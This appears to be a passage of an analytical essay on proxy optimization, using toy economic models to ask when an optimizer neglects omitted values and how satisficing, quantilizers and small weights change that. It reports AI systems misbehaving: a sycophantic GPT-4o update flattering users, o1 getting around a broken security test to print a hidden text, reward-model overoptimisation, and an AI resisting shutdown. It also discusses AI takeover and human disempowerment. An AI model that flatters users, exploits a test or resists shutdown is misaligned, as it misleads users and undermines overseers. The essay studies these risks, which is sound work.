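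Theorem 3 in the paper states that the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities. An efficient robot will then move resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. Any move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, provided the robot stays close enough to the starting state. The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as the robot moves resources. At (15, 5) the proxy should contain y, but if the robot moves past (10, 10), x becomes more sensitive than y.

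Revision gives a stronger result when the robot also holds omitted attributes constant. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the world then converges to the best feasible state. For example, suppose the recommendation site has revenue at 9, engagement quality and diversity at 3 each, and well-being at 1, for a total of 16. The squares of these levels add up to 100, the site's limit.

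1. Well-being is the most sensitive attribute and revenue the least. A proxy that adds these two brings both to 6.4, and the total rises to 18.8.
2. Revenue is now tied for least sensitive, and engagement quality for most. A proxy that adds these two brings both to 5, and the total rises to 19.4.
3. A proxy that adds diversity and well-being brings both of them to 5 as well. The total is 20, the highest possible.

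No proxy in this sequence contained more than two of the four attributes, yet none of the four ended at zero.

### How fast the world may change between revisions

Each proxy is reliable only near the state people chose it for, so they have to replace it before the robot moves too far from that state. Proposition 4 in the paper expresses this as a limit on speed. The robot's speed multiplied by the time between revisions must not exceed the distance over which the proxy is reliable.

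With a budget of 20, suppose the world is at (15, 5) and the proxy counts only y. True utility rises from 8.66 to 10 as the robot moves the world to (10, 10), then falls back to 8.66 at (5, 15). The robot can therefore shift 10 units of resources before people are worse off than when they started. They have ten months to replace the proxy if the robot shifts 1 unit a month, but only two if it shifts 5.

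People have less time before the robot makes them worse off if it redirects a larger share of the economy each month. A bigger economy does not necessarily shorten that time. If the budget is 40 and the world is at (30, 10), the robot can shift 20 units before people are worse off than when it started. If it works twice as fast as a robot in an economy half the size, it takes just as long to reach that point.

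Rapid growth can have this effect even if the robot controls only new resources. Suppose the world is at (2, 8), where x is the more sensitive attribute, and a proxy that counts x directs all growth into x. The proxy directs growth correctly until x reaches 8, when the budget has grown from 10 to 16. After that, new resources would do more good in y. An economy that grows by 3% a year reaches that point in about 16 years, and one that grows by 30% a year in less than two. If people need a year to agree on a new proxy, they can wait about 15 years before starting in the first economy, but only about nine months in the second.

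### Objections to revision

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, doubts that people could carry out this procedure. Different attributes become the most sensitive in different states, so people would need to measure all of them. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to measure the sensitivities, which requires measuring the true utility that the proxy replaces. On the recommendation site, someone would have to notice that community well-being was the most neglected attribute and then measure it.

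Neth also objects that the result about reaching the best state assumes there is no limit to how bad things can get. This seems less serious, because revision still helps people who start at (15, 5) even though their true utility, √(xy), cannot fall below zero.

A revised proxy that includes every attribute can still weight them wrongly. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on both. If it values meals too highly relative to satisfaction, the best plan by its own standard may be to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

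An experiment on language models suggests that revision can work when reliable feedback is available. Developers often train a model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. After enough training, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process four times, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model each time. A much larger model supplied the preferences in place of people. The gap between the scores and the larger model's judgments narrowed, though the gains leveled off after three rounds.

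The best results came from pooling the preferences from every round and restarting each round from the original language model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, the model could not recover from the damage of earlier rounds, even with a newer reward model. Nobody can restart an economy the way developers can restart a model from a saved copy. The larger model also supplied judgments of true quality, which Neth argues people often lack.

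### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the optimizer work until things start to get worse, then stop it, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things might get worse from the start.

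OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The new model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. It had done well on automated evaluations and in a small user trial, but some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then started restoring the old version three days after completing the rollout. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

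The harm in this case appeared within days, and the old version was still available. OpenAI also says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery mattered more as that use grew, but the company had no release test for it.

Neth recognizes that harm is often harder to detect. It may appear only after a delay, or something other than the optimizer may have caused it. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

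Growth can also keep true utility rising while the optimizer makes the mix worse. In the earlier example, the budget grows by a factor of 2.5 each period while y's share of it halves. True utility, √(xy), still rises from 5 to 10.8 to 20.7 over the first two periods, so people have no reason to stop, although an even split would have taken them from 5 to 12.5 to 31.25. If growth then ends and y's share halves once more, true utility drops to 15.1. People following the rule would now stop, with less than half of what an even split of the same budget would give them.

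## Objectives that can be satisfied, or that care a little

Floors and revisions restrain an optimizer from outside, but its own proxy might also lead it to spare an omitted attribute. The theorem does not cover a proxy that stops rising at some point or gives y a little weight, and many real objectives do one or the other. A school that needs 500 chairs has no use for a 501st, and a company that exists to make money may still give a little weight to the town around it.

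### A target that the optimizer can meet

Suppose the proxy counts only x and stops rising when x reaches 20. Economists call this satiation. Up to a budget of 20, the optimizer still spends everything on x. With a budget of 30, it can reach the maximum score with 10 units left over. It might then end anywhere from (20, 10) to (30, 0), because all these states have the same score.

Growth therefore removes the pressure on y but gives the optimizer no reason to raise it, so the outcome depends on when the optimizer took over. If the economy had already grown to (15, 15), the optimizer can move 5 units from y to x and stop at (20, 10). If it took over at (5, 5), when the budget was 10, it had reduced y to zero before the budget passed 20. After that, y stays at zero unless somebody else puts the spare resources into it. The optimizer would lose nothing by letting them, but if y is a species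 or a language, it may be impossible to restore.

If an optimizer chose at random among the frontier states with at least 20 of x, it would leave y at 5 on average with a budget of 30 and at 40 with a budget of 100, but the proxy doesn't require it to choose at random.

The economist Herbert Simon called it "satisficing" to aim for an acceptable level instead of the best possible one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulates an agent of this kind that learns by trial which of several options to choose. When the researchers set its target too high, it never stopped exploring. Growth creates slack only if the target stays within reach. A company whose sales target rises by 10% a year in an economy growing by 3% will soon have no slack.

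### Why uncertainty restores the corner

An optimizer can stop at a target only if it counts the target as met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, explains that once the AI has apparently made ten paperclips, it will always value trying to become more certain of this over stopping, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be wrong.

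Suppose the optimizer maximizes the probability that it has met its target, and that this probability is 1 − e^(−x/10), where x is the amount it spends on making and checking paperclips. Spending 10 units gives 63%, 30 units gives 95%, and 100 units gives 99.995%. No amount gives 100%. Each further unit raises the proxy, so the optimizer spends its whole budget on x, however large the budget is. With a budget of 100, it would not give even one unit to y, although doing so would lower its probability of success by only about five in a million.

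The proxy in this example can never exceed 1, but it never stops rising. A cap on the total reward therefore produces satiation only if the optimizer can reach the cap.

A deadline helps somewhat, because an AI that has to make ten paperclips by noon gains nothing from checking them in the afternoon. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to achieve, would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. With more resources, the AI could still do more checking before noon.

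Another remedy is to let the optimizer stop before it is certain of success. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an AI that only needs an expected total of nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Under the formula above, an optimizer that only needs a 95% probability of success can stop after using about 30 units, which leaves about 70 from a budget of 100.

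A capped reward can also disrupt learning, even when the best strategy under that reward is harmless. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned one reward for reaching the goal and another for relieving three artificial needs that built up over time. The total from the second reward was capped at 0.75 per attempt. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, the agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

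The reward favored reaching the goal over giving up. In all 200 grid layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than an agent could get by failing. The best routes used the reset once or twice and still finished, but the learning algorithm did not find them, and the agents went on acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored performance on the task in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20. The cap limited what the agents could gain from the reset, but it didn't keep them working on the task, even though their objective included it.

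### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Armstrong doubts that a satisficer, an AI that accepts any plan with a good enough expected result, would remain one. One such plan is to build a maximizer to do the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He writes that if a very lazy person could create genies that were not lazy, creating them might be the laziest thing to do.

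The argument shows only that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because the rule permits that plan along with many others and does not rank them. A larger budget makes more plans good enough, including some that leave y at zero and some that don't.

Yudkowsky also gives a commercial reason to expect maximizers. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and he argues that training on hard problems produces systems that don't give up easily. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model found another fault that let it start the program itself, with a command that printed the text.

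The episode is good evidence of persistence. But a persistent system can still stop when it reaches its target, so the episode does not show that an AI would keep using resources afterward.

More generally, Yudkowsky expects that if training gives an AI system an objective with a hundred parts, a little more energy could always advance at least one of them. One weak goal without a limit is enough for the optimizer to use up everything left over once the other goals are satisfied. For example, suppose the proxy counts x up to 20 and adds 0.001 for each unit of a third attribute, w. With a budget of 1,000, the optimizer spends 20 on x and 980 on w, and y gets nothing.

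### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a kind of satisficer that does specify how to choose among acceptable plans. It starts with a distribution of possible actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top 10% or some other top fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes any particular action at most ten times as likely as it is under the original distribution. If people would do something disastrous in one decision out of 10,000, the quantilizer does it in at most one out of 1,000. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of imitating people. With the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

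A satisficer might build a maximizer, since that may be an effective way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely would. This safeguard weakens as people hand more of their work to powerful optimizers, because delegating to one then becomes a typical human action.

Growth helps y under a quantilizer only if typical actions change with the budget. Suppose people give y between 20% and 60% of the budget, with every share in that range equally likely, and the proxy counts only x. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of these choices gives y between 20% and 24%, which averages 2.2 units with a budget of 10 and 220 with a budget of 1,000. But if developers had recorded the choices as amounts when the budget was 10, from 2 to 6 units, the quantilizer would leave y at about 2.2 even with a budget of 1,000.

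According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A harmful plan that takes five steps shows why. If people would take each step one time in 100, they would carry out the whole plan once in 10 billion tries. A quantilizer that is ten times as likely to take each step could carry it out once in 100,000.

Developers already use a close relative of quantilization called best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single try, so best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer that uses the top 10%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how true quality suffers as N increases, because the selected answers become less typical and the reward model judges unusual answers less accurately. The paper's remedy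 is to lower the scores of unusual answers. More computing power makes a larger N practical, so growth weakens this restraint unless someone decides to keep N small.

### Several thresholds at once

An objective can also set thresholds for several attributes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for language models that optimizes one main criterion while keeping the others above acceptable levels. Once those levels are met, any further improvement goes to the main criterion. The method outperformed standard ones when GPT-4 judged the answers.

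In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose satisficing without a main criterion. They define satisficing as meeting several thresholds together, where a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another, and taking no single objective to an extreme. They write from the standpoint of post-growth economics, which holds that wealthy countries should pursue wellbeing, equity and sustainability instead of a larger GDP. As a guide, they use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut," which sets minimum levels for social needs such as health and education and maximum levels for environmental pressures such as climate change and water use.

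In the two-attribute example, suppose the thresholds are 20 for x and 10 for y. A budget of 30 can meet both. A budget of 20 cannot, and the thresholds alone don't determine which shortfall is worse. A budget of 60 leaves 30 units to spare, but a third attribute, z, that has no threshold may still get none of them. The Doughnut covers far more attributes than most proxies do, but people still have to choose which ones to include, and they could leave out something important.

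The proposal also includes caps on resource use, such as limits on the energy data centers consume, and these could protect z even if no one has identified it. If the economy may use only 30 of its 60 units, the other 30 stay as they are. This works if z is something like wild land, which exists until someone uses it up. A cap doesn't help with things people have to produce, such as care for the elderly, and the economy loses whatever the unused 30 units could have added to x and y.

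O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI whose task is to provide enough for everyone than from one that maximizes GDP. That is plausible, but an AI that tries to be as certain as possible that it has met the thresholds would have Bostrom's reason to keep using resources. It also matters who builds the AI. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI labs into not-for-profit organizations, because they think competition for profit conflicts with safety. Yudkowsky expects that if one company stopped at an easygoing AI, others would carry on, and he thinks the only answer is an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

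### Small weights

So far the proxy has left out y. Suppose it instead includes y with a weight ε of 0.01. The effect depends on the rest of the formula. In the table, log is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as its argument increases.

| Proxy | y with a budget of 10 | y with a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log x + 0.01 log y | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| log x + 0.01y | 0 | 900 |
| x + 0.01y | 0 | 0 |
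| x + 0.01 log y | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The optimizer gives each unit of resources to whichever attribute adds more to the proxy. If the proxy is log x + 0.01 log y, another unit of x adds about 1/x and another unit of y adds about 0.01/y. These are equal when y is 1% of x, so the optimizer keeps that ratio as the budget grows, and y grows in proportion to the budget.

If the objective is log x + 0.01y, another unit of y always adds 0.01. Another unit of x adds more than that until x reaches 100, and less from then on. The optimizer therefore puts the first 100 units into x and all the rest into y. In general, if the weight on y is ε, the optimizer puts nothing into y until the budget passes 1/ε.

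With the objective x + 0.01y, another unit of x always adds 1 and another unit of y always adds 0.01, so y gets nothing at any budget. With x + 0.01 log y, the first tiny amount of y adds a great deal, but once y reaches 0.01, another unit of x always adds more than another unit of y.

These cases differ in the proxy's curvature, meaning how quickly the value of another unit declines as the amount increases. If the value of another unit of x falls toward zero, and another unit of y always adds something, y eventually grows without limit, however small its weight. If another unit of x always adds at least some fixed amount, y never grows beyond the point where another unit of y adds less than that amount.

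Curvature can also solve the paperclip problem. If the proxy is 1 − e^(−x/10) + 0.01y, the optimizer stops checking after spending about 23 units. With a budget of 1,000, it gives the other 977 to y. Similarly, people stop counting their paperclips because they have other things to do.

Biased growth changes y in only the last of the four rows, where the objective is x + 0.01 log y. If technology triples the amount of x that each unit of resources yields, y in that row falls by two-thirds, from 0.01 to about 0.0033.

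Even when growth helps, it may take a long time. If the objective is log x + 0.01y, and the economy starts at 10 and grows by 3% a year, y stays at zero for 78 years. If the weight on y were one in a million, y would stay at zero for about 390 years.

### Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to refute the argument, made by some supporters of rapid AI development, that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so the AI would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. He argues that the AI wouldn't leave the gap merely because the loss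 is small, just as Arnault won't send someone $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

An AI whose objective gives Earth no value faces the same trade as in the theorem, because leaving the gap gives up a little and gains nothing. Earth couldn't rely on random generosity either. If Arnault spent his fortune $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he could make about 2.2 billion purchases, but there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

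Yudkowsky then argues that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In his view, whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his wealth.

The table shows that this is true of only some objectives. An AI that maximizes x + 0.01y spends nothing on y however rich it becomes. An AI that maximizes log x + 0.01y also spends nothing on y with a budget of 10, but it spends 900 units on y with a budget of 1,000. The size of the solar system is therefore irrelevant if an AI is completely indifferent to people, but it could be decisive if the AI cares about them slightly and has diminishing returns to everything else.

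### Whether AI would care a little, and about what

Paul Christiano had already argued that slight concern is fairly likely, in an online exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI. By this he meant a willingness to spend a little on helping existing weak beings get what they want. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on this. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he found it strange to be confident that AI would spend less than a trillionth. AI systems also learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and their training rewards them for treating people well. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

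He thought that if an AI devoted even a billionth of its resources to kindness, people would not have to die. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight is consistent with this, since leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would take a little under half a billionth of the sun's output. A trillionth would supply only about 0.2% of that sunlight, though it could still power every human body many times over.

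Christiano measured kindness by the share of resources an AI would spend on people, which results from its objective and is different from the weight the objective gives them. In the table, the same weight of 0.01 leads to shares of 1%, 90%, zero and 0.001% when the budget is 1,000. Predicting whether people would get a billionth of the resources therefore requires knowing the curvature of the AI's objective as well as the weight it gives them.

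Christiano also reasoned that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that some of them are kind. Yudkowsky argued from the same messiness that one of an AI's goals will have no limit. Both could be right. Suppose the proxy is log x + 0.01w + 0.001 log y, where w is the goal without a limit and y is the target of a kind preference. Once the budget passes about 100, x stays at 100, y stays at 0.1 and all further growth goes to w. If the last term were 0.001y instead, y would get nothing at any budget, because a unit of w would always be worth ten times as much as a unit of y.

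Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would find the right way. For example, it might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful wishers would survive the results. Soares also questioned whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could spend it to help them grow into beings that understand friendship.

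In terms of the model, Soares expects the small weight to fall on a neighboring attribute, v, that resembles y. The proxy still omits y, so growth does not increase it. If the proxy is log x + 0.01v and the budget is 1,000, the optimizer provides 900 units of v and none of y.

Christiano replied that people usually try something else when they find that the person they're trying to help hates the help. An AI would not need a complete theory of human interests to learn that people object to being killed. This is a good answer if the AI's concern includes asking people what they want, but Christiano's reply does not show that training would produce such concern. Soares did come to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit its own preferences.

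Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a LessWrong essay, answers that farm animals suffer as a side effect of a process that is useful to people, whereas an advanced AI would have no use for humanity and so nothing to gain by treating it badly. The essay predicts that AI systems trained on human writing will value human welfare at least slightly. In that case, humanity would live well on a tiny share of the available resources but permanently lose the rest, including most of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies.

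One commenter objected that this outcome requires a very particular amount of concern, because humanity dies out with slightly less and gets a real share of power with slightly more. The objection is strongest for proxies like x + εy, where the optimizer jumps from one extreme to the other as ε passes 1. If both terms are logarithms, y's share changes smoothly with the weight, and a wide range of small weights gives people a small share.

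Another commenter argued that before an AI has the resources of the solar system, it might find it most efficient to turn the living world into computing hardware, and it might care more about its immediate goals than about humanity's long-term survival. The essay's author conceded that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that maximized log x + 0.01y would behave similarly, keeping y at zero until its budget reached 100 and then devoting all further growth to y.

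## When the omitted attribute is useful for production

An optimizer can have a reason to preserve an attribute that its objective omits if that attribute helps produce what the objective counts. A delivery company that cares only about parcels still needs drivers who are well enough to drive. The theorem excludes such cases because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any attribute always uses resources.

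One objection is that this assumption builds in the tradeoff. If everything people value competes for the same resources by definition, an optimizer that ignores some of those things will sacrifice them. On this view, the paper starts from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and uses a setting in which the law must hold. Readers can then learn from the model what follows when tradeoffs are unavoidable, but not how often tradeoffs are unavoidable.

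The model assumes that more of one attribute means less of another. This isn't always true at first, but an optimizer tends to make it true. A badly run company can often improve its drivers' health and deliver more parcels at the same time. An optimizer makes every such improvement it can find, and after that, it can only get more of one by giving up some of the other. How much of the omitted attribute is left at that point is an open question.

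### Drivers' health and parcels

Suppose the proxy counts only parcels delivered, x. The company has R units of resources and spends k of them on its drivers' health, the omitted attribute. Each unit of spending buys one unit of health, and the other R − k units go to vans. Deliveries are

x = A·k^α·(R − k)^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily deliveries depend on health.

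Moving a little spending from vans to health changes x in proportion to α/k − (1 − α)/(R − k). This is positive when k is below αR and negative when k is above αR, so the optimizer spends a fraction α of its budget on health, even though the proxy omits health. If α is 0.3, health spending is 3 with a budget of 10, 6 with a budget of 20, and 30 with a budget of 100.

The second step of the theorem's proof fails here when k is below αR, because cutting health pays for more vans but loses more deliveries than the vans add, so nothing is left over to raise x. The proof still works when k is above αR. A company that starts with 5 units of health and a budget of 10 will cut health to 3, and health will not return to 5 until the budget reaches about 16.7.

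The formula k = αR does not contain A, so health rises only when resources grow. If a better route planner doubles the deliveries that the same drivers and vans can make, health stays at 3.

The company also keeps its drivers only as healthy as deliveries require. If people's true utility is √(xk), the best split gives 65% of the budget to health. The optimizer gives health 30%, which provides people with 77% of the best attainable utility, whatever the budget. The company has no interest in drivers' health after they retire. Health in old age doesn't contribute to deliveries, so it is a separate attribute, and the theorem applies to it in full.

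Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with King Midas, who starved because his touch turned his food to gold. An optimizer that valued only gold but needed Midas's hands to make it would have fed him so he could keep making it, whether or not he was happy.

### When machines can do the same job

Now suppose the company can buy self-driving vans. It spends k on drivers' health and m on machines, with k + m = R, and deliveries are

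x = (k^r + (Mm)^r)^(1/r)

where M is the productivity of the machines. The number r, which is below 1, determines how easily machines can replace healthy drivers. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which here refers to production and not to people's values.

At the best split, the last unit spent on health adds as much to x as the last unit spent on machines, so k^(r−1) = M^r·m^(r−1), which rearranges to k/m = M^(1−σ). The table gives health's share of the budget.

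| Machine productivity, M | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 99 | 91% | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

When σ is below 1, machines and drivers are complements. Better machines make drivers the bottleneck, so the optimizer spends more on drivers' health, even if the budget hasn't grown. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and better machines draw resources away from drivers, much as engines drew resources away from working horses. If they are perfect substitutes, the optimizer returns to the corner, with health at zero, as soon as M passes 1.

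Health can increase even as its share of the budget falls. The amount of health is R/(1 + M^(σ−1)). When σ is 2, health increases only if the budget grows more than fivefold as M rises from 1 to 9, or more than fiftyfold as M rises from 1 to 99. Once M is large, health increases only if the budget grows more than about σ − 1 times as fast as M. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, machines can therefore improve by about 3% a year without reducing health if σ is 2, but only by about 1.5% a year if σ is 3.

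Better machines may also enlarge the budget, because the company can reinvest what it earns. If the budget grows by the same factor as output per unit of resources, health rises when σ is below 2 and falls when σ is above 2. For example, when σ is 3, raising M from 1 to 9 makes each unit of resources 6.4 times as productive. Even if the budget also becomes 6.4 times as large, health falls to less than a sixth of its original level.

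### People as a useful attribute

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to people in general. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labor and thought, so they cannot neglect people's needs for long without failing. In the notation above, the economy spends k on people partly because they are useful to it.

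If this is right, it weakens Ben Garfinkel's historical argument that life has kept getting better while societies have increasingly relied on proxies. Throughout that time, production needed people who were fed, educated and reasonably healthy. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that life would keep getting better in an economy that no longer needs such people.

Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, although machines improved enormously. The formula gives a steady share if σ is close to 1, or if technology makes workers more productive along with machines, so that M, which measures machines relative to workers, hardly changes. Their account of past technology is closer to the second case. Machines made people more efficient, or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic while people moved into more complex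 work. They expect AI to be different because it could also do the work that people would move into. That would raise both M and σ.

Investment in people may fall before machines take over their jobs. Suppose training a worker costs 1 unit and adds 0.3 units of output a year. Over ten years the training returns 3 units, but if a machine will take over the job in two years, it returns only 0.6 and the company won't pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and argue that it reinforces itself, because a less skilled workforce makes automation more attractive.

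They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the share k/R falls but the amount k does not. People remain wealthy, perhaps because they own capital or receive payments from the government, but they direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, k falls too, and people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

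Pensioners and people too ill to work produce nothing for the market, but in many societies they receive income and care because voters and relatives value them. This suggests that usefulness is not people's only protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people's deliberate influence over society also depends on their usefulness. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages, and the companies that earn those profits can use them to influence policy. The strength of this effect is hard to estimate because, as they point out, nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human labor.

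### Attributes that tend to rise together

Attributes can also rise and fall together without one being an input to another. A video site would struggle to increase viewing time without offering some videos that people enjoy. An optimizer chooses actions rather than attribute levels, and most actions affect many attributes at once. The things people value therefore tend to be correlated among the states that are easy to reach. Raising two of them without raising a third is even harder than raising one alone, so each attribute added to a proxy also gives some protection to those still missing.

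A more capable optimizer can reach states with much more of one attribute than the other. Suppose x + k equals the budget R, the proxy counts only x, and an optimizer with capability c can reduce k to x/c but no lower. It then leaves k at R/(1 + c), which is the formula for σ = 2 with capability in place of machine productivity. The table gives the results for R = 10, with √(xk) as people's true utility.

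| Capability, c | x | k | True utility as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 60% |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20% |

The proxy is equally wrong in every row, but people lose more from the error as capability increases. If people will accept a loss of up to 20%, the proxy is good enough for an optimizer with capability 4 but not for one with capability 9. A larger budget offsets some of this. If the budget doubles while capability rises from 4 to 9, k stays at 2 but falls from a fifth of the total to a tenth.

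At any level of capability, then, a proxy still works if its error is small enough, and the error it can tolerate shrinks as capability grows. But better AI may also be better at learning what people value from their choices and feedback, which would make the proxies more accurate. Whether things go well depends on whether capability or proxy accuracy improves faster. We can't determine that from this argument, though experiments with learning systems can measure parts of it.

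Consumer goods give a rough indication of how wide the margin is now. The market for air conditioners, for example, optimizes for profit, customer ratings and professional reviews. If the models that do best on those measures are poor choices for the people who buy them, the margin is already narrow for optimizers no more capable than today's companies. Proxies have many more ways to fall behind than to keep up, but that doesn't make falling behind more likely, because developers are trying to find the ways that keep up.

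Neth also regards correlations as fragile. In his example, a university department uses the number of papers it publishes as a proxy for research success. At first this leads to more good research, but time is limited, and the department eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper. Neth suggests the theorem explains why the correlation disappears: the optimizer drives significance and originality, which the proxy omits, to their minimum.

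This explanation assumes that more originality always means fewer publications. If referees reject unoriginal papers, originality also helps produce publications, so some of it survives. How much survives depends on whether the department can find an easier way to get papers past the referees, just as the drivers' health depends on the price and quality of self-driving vans.

### Shared attributes

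The delivery company looks after its drivers because it loses parcels if it doesn't. But many useful attributes are shared, so whoever neglects them bears only a small part of the loss.

Suppose 100 companies of equal size depend on a river, and k is the total they spend on keeping it clean. Each company's output follows the first formula, with α at 0.3 and the company's own remaining resources in place of R − k. A single owner of all 100 companies would spend 30% of the total budget on the river. A company acting alone pays the full cost of its spending but gets only a hundredth of the benefit, so together the companies spend about 0.4% of the total budget. If that budget is 10 units, they spend 0.04 units on the river instead of 3.

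The effect of growth then depends on whether companies get larger or more numerous. Spending on the river doubles if every company doubles in size, but it hardly changes if the number of companies doubles and their size stays the same.

### Clean and dirty technology

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, study a growing economy with a shared attribute of this kind. Companies make a final product from a clean input and a dirty one. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, which people value but which has no price. The environment can recover from some damage, but if its quality reaches zero, it stays there, which the paper calls an environmental disaster.

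In the model, technology improves because researchers seek profitable inventions for either the clean input or the dirty one. Research is more profitable for an input that has a high price, a large market or already advanced technology, which new inventions can build on. When the two inputs are substitutes, market size and advanced technology together outweigh price. Dirty technology starts well ahead, so it attracts all the research and gets further ahead. With no policy, dirty production then grows without limit and the economy always ends in disaster.

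In another version of the model, people don't value the environment for its own sake, but damage to it makes both inputs harder to produce. The economy still either reaches disaster or its consumption falls toward zero. No company has a reason to pollute less, because its own pollution has almost no effect on its productivity.

The policy needed to prevent disaster depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. The dividing line of 1.5 assumes that a third of income goes to machines, as in the paper's numerical example.

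| Clean and dirty inputs | What it takes to prevent disaster |
|---|---|
| Strong substitutes (σ of 1.5 or more) | A temporary subsidy for clean research, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Weak substitutes (σ between 1 and 1.5) | Permanent policy |
| Complements (σ below 1) | An end to long-run growth |

If the clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, the subsidy lasts until clean technology is far enough ahead that researchers prefer it without the subsidy. Workers also move to the clean sector, and dirty production stops growing. If the inputs are weak substitutes, research still moves to the clean sector, but progress there raises the relative price of the dirty input, and companies keep producing more of it. If the inputs are complements, the economy cannot grow without more of both.

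Easy substitution hurt the omitted attribute in the delivery company, where machines replaced the healthy drivers, but it helps here because clean inputs replace the damaging ones. Easy substitution also allows the policy to end, whereas a floor has to stay in place for as long as the optimizer would gain by crossing it. After the subsidy ends, companies and researchers still care only about profit, but the most profitable technology now happens to spare the environment.

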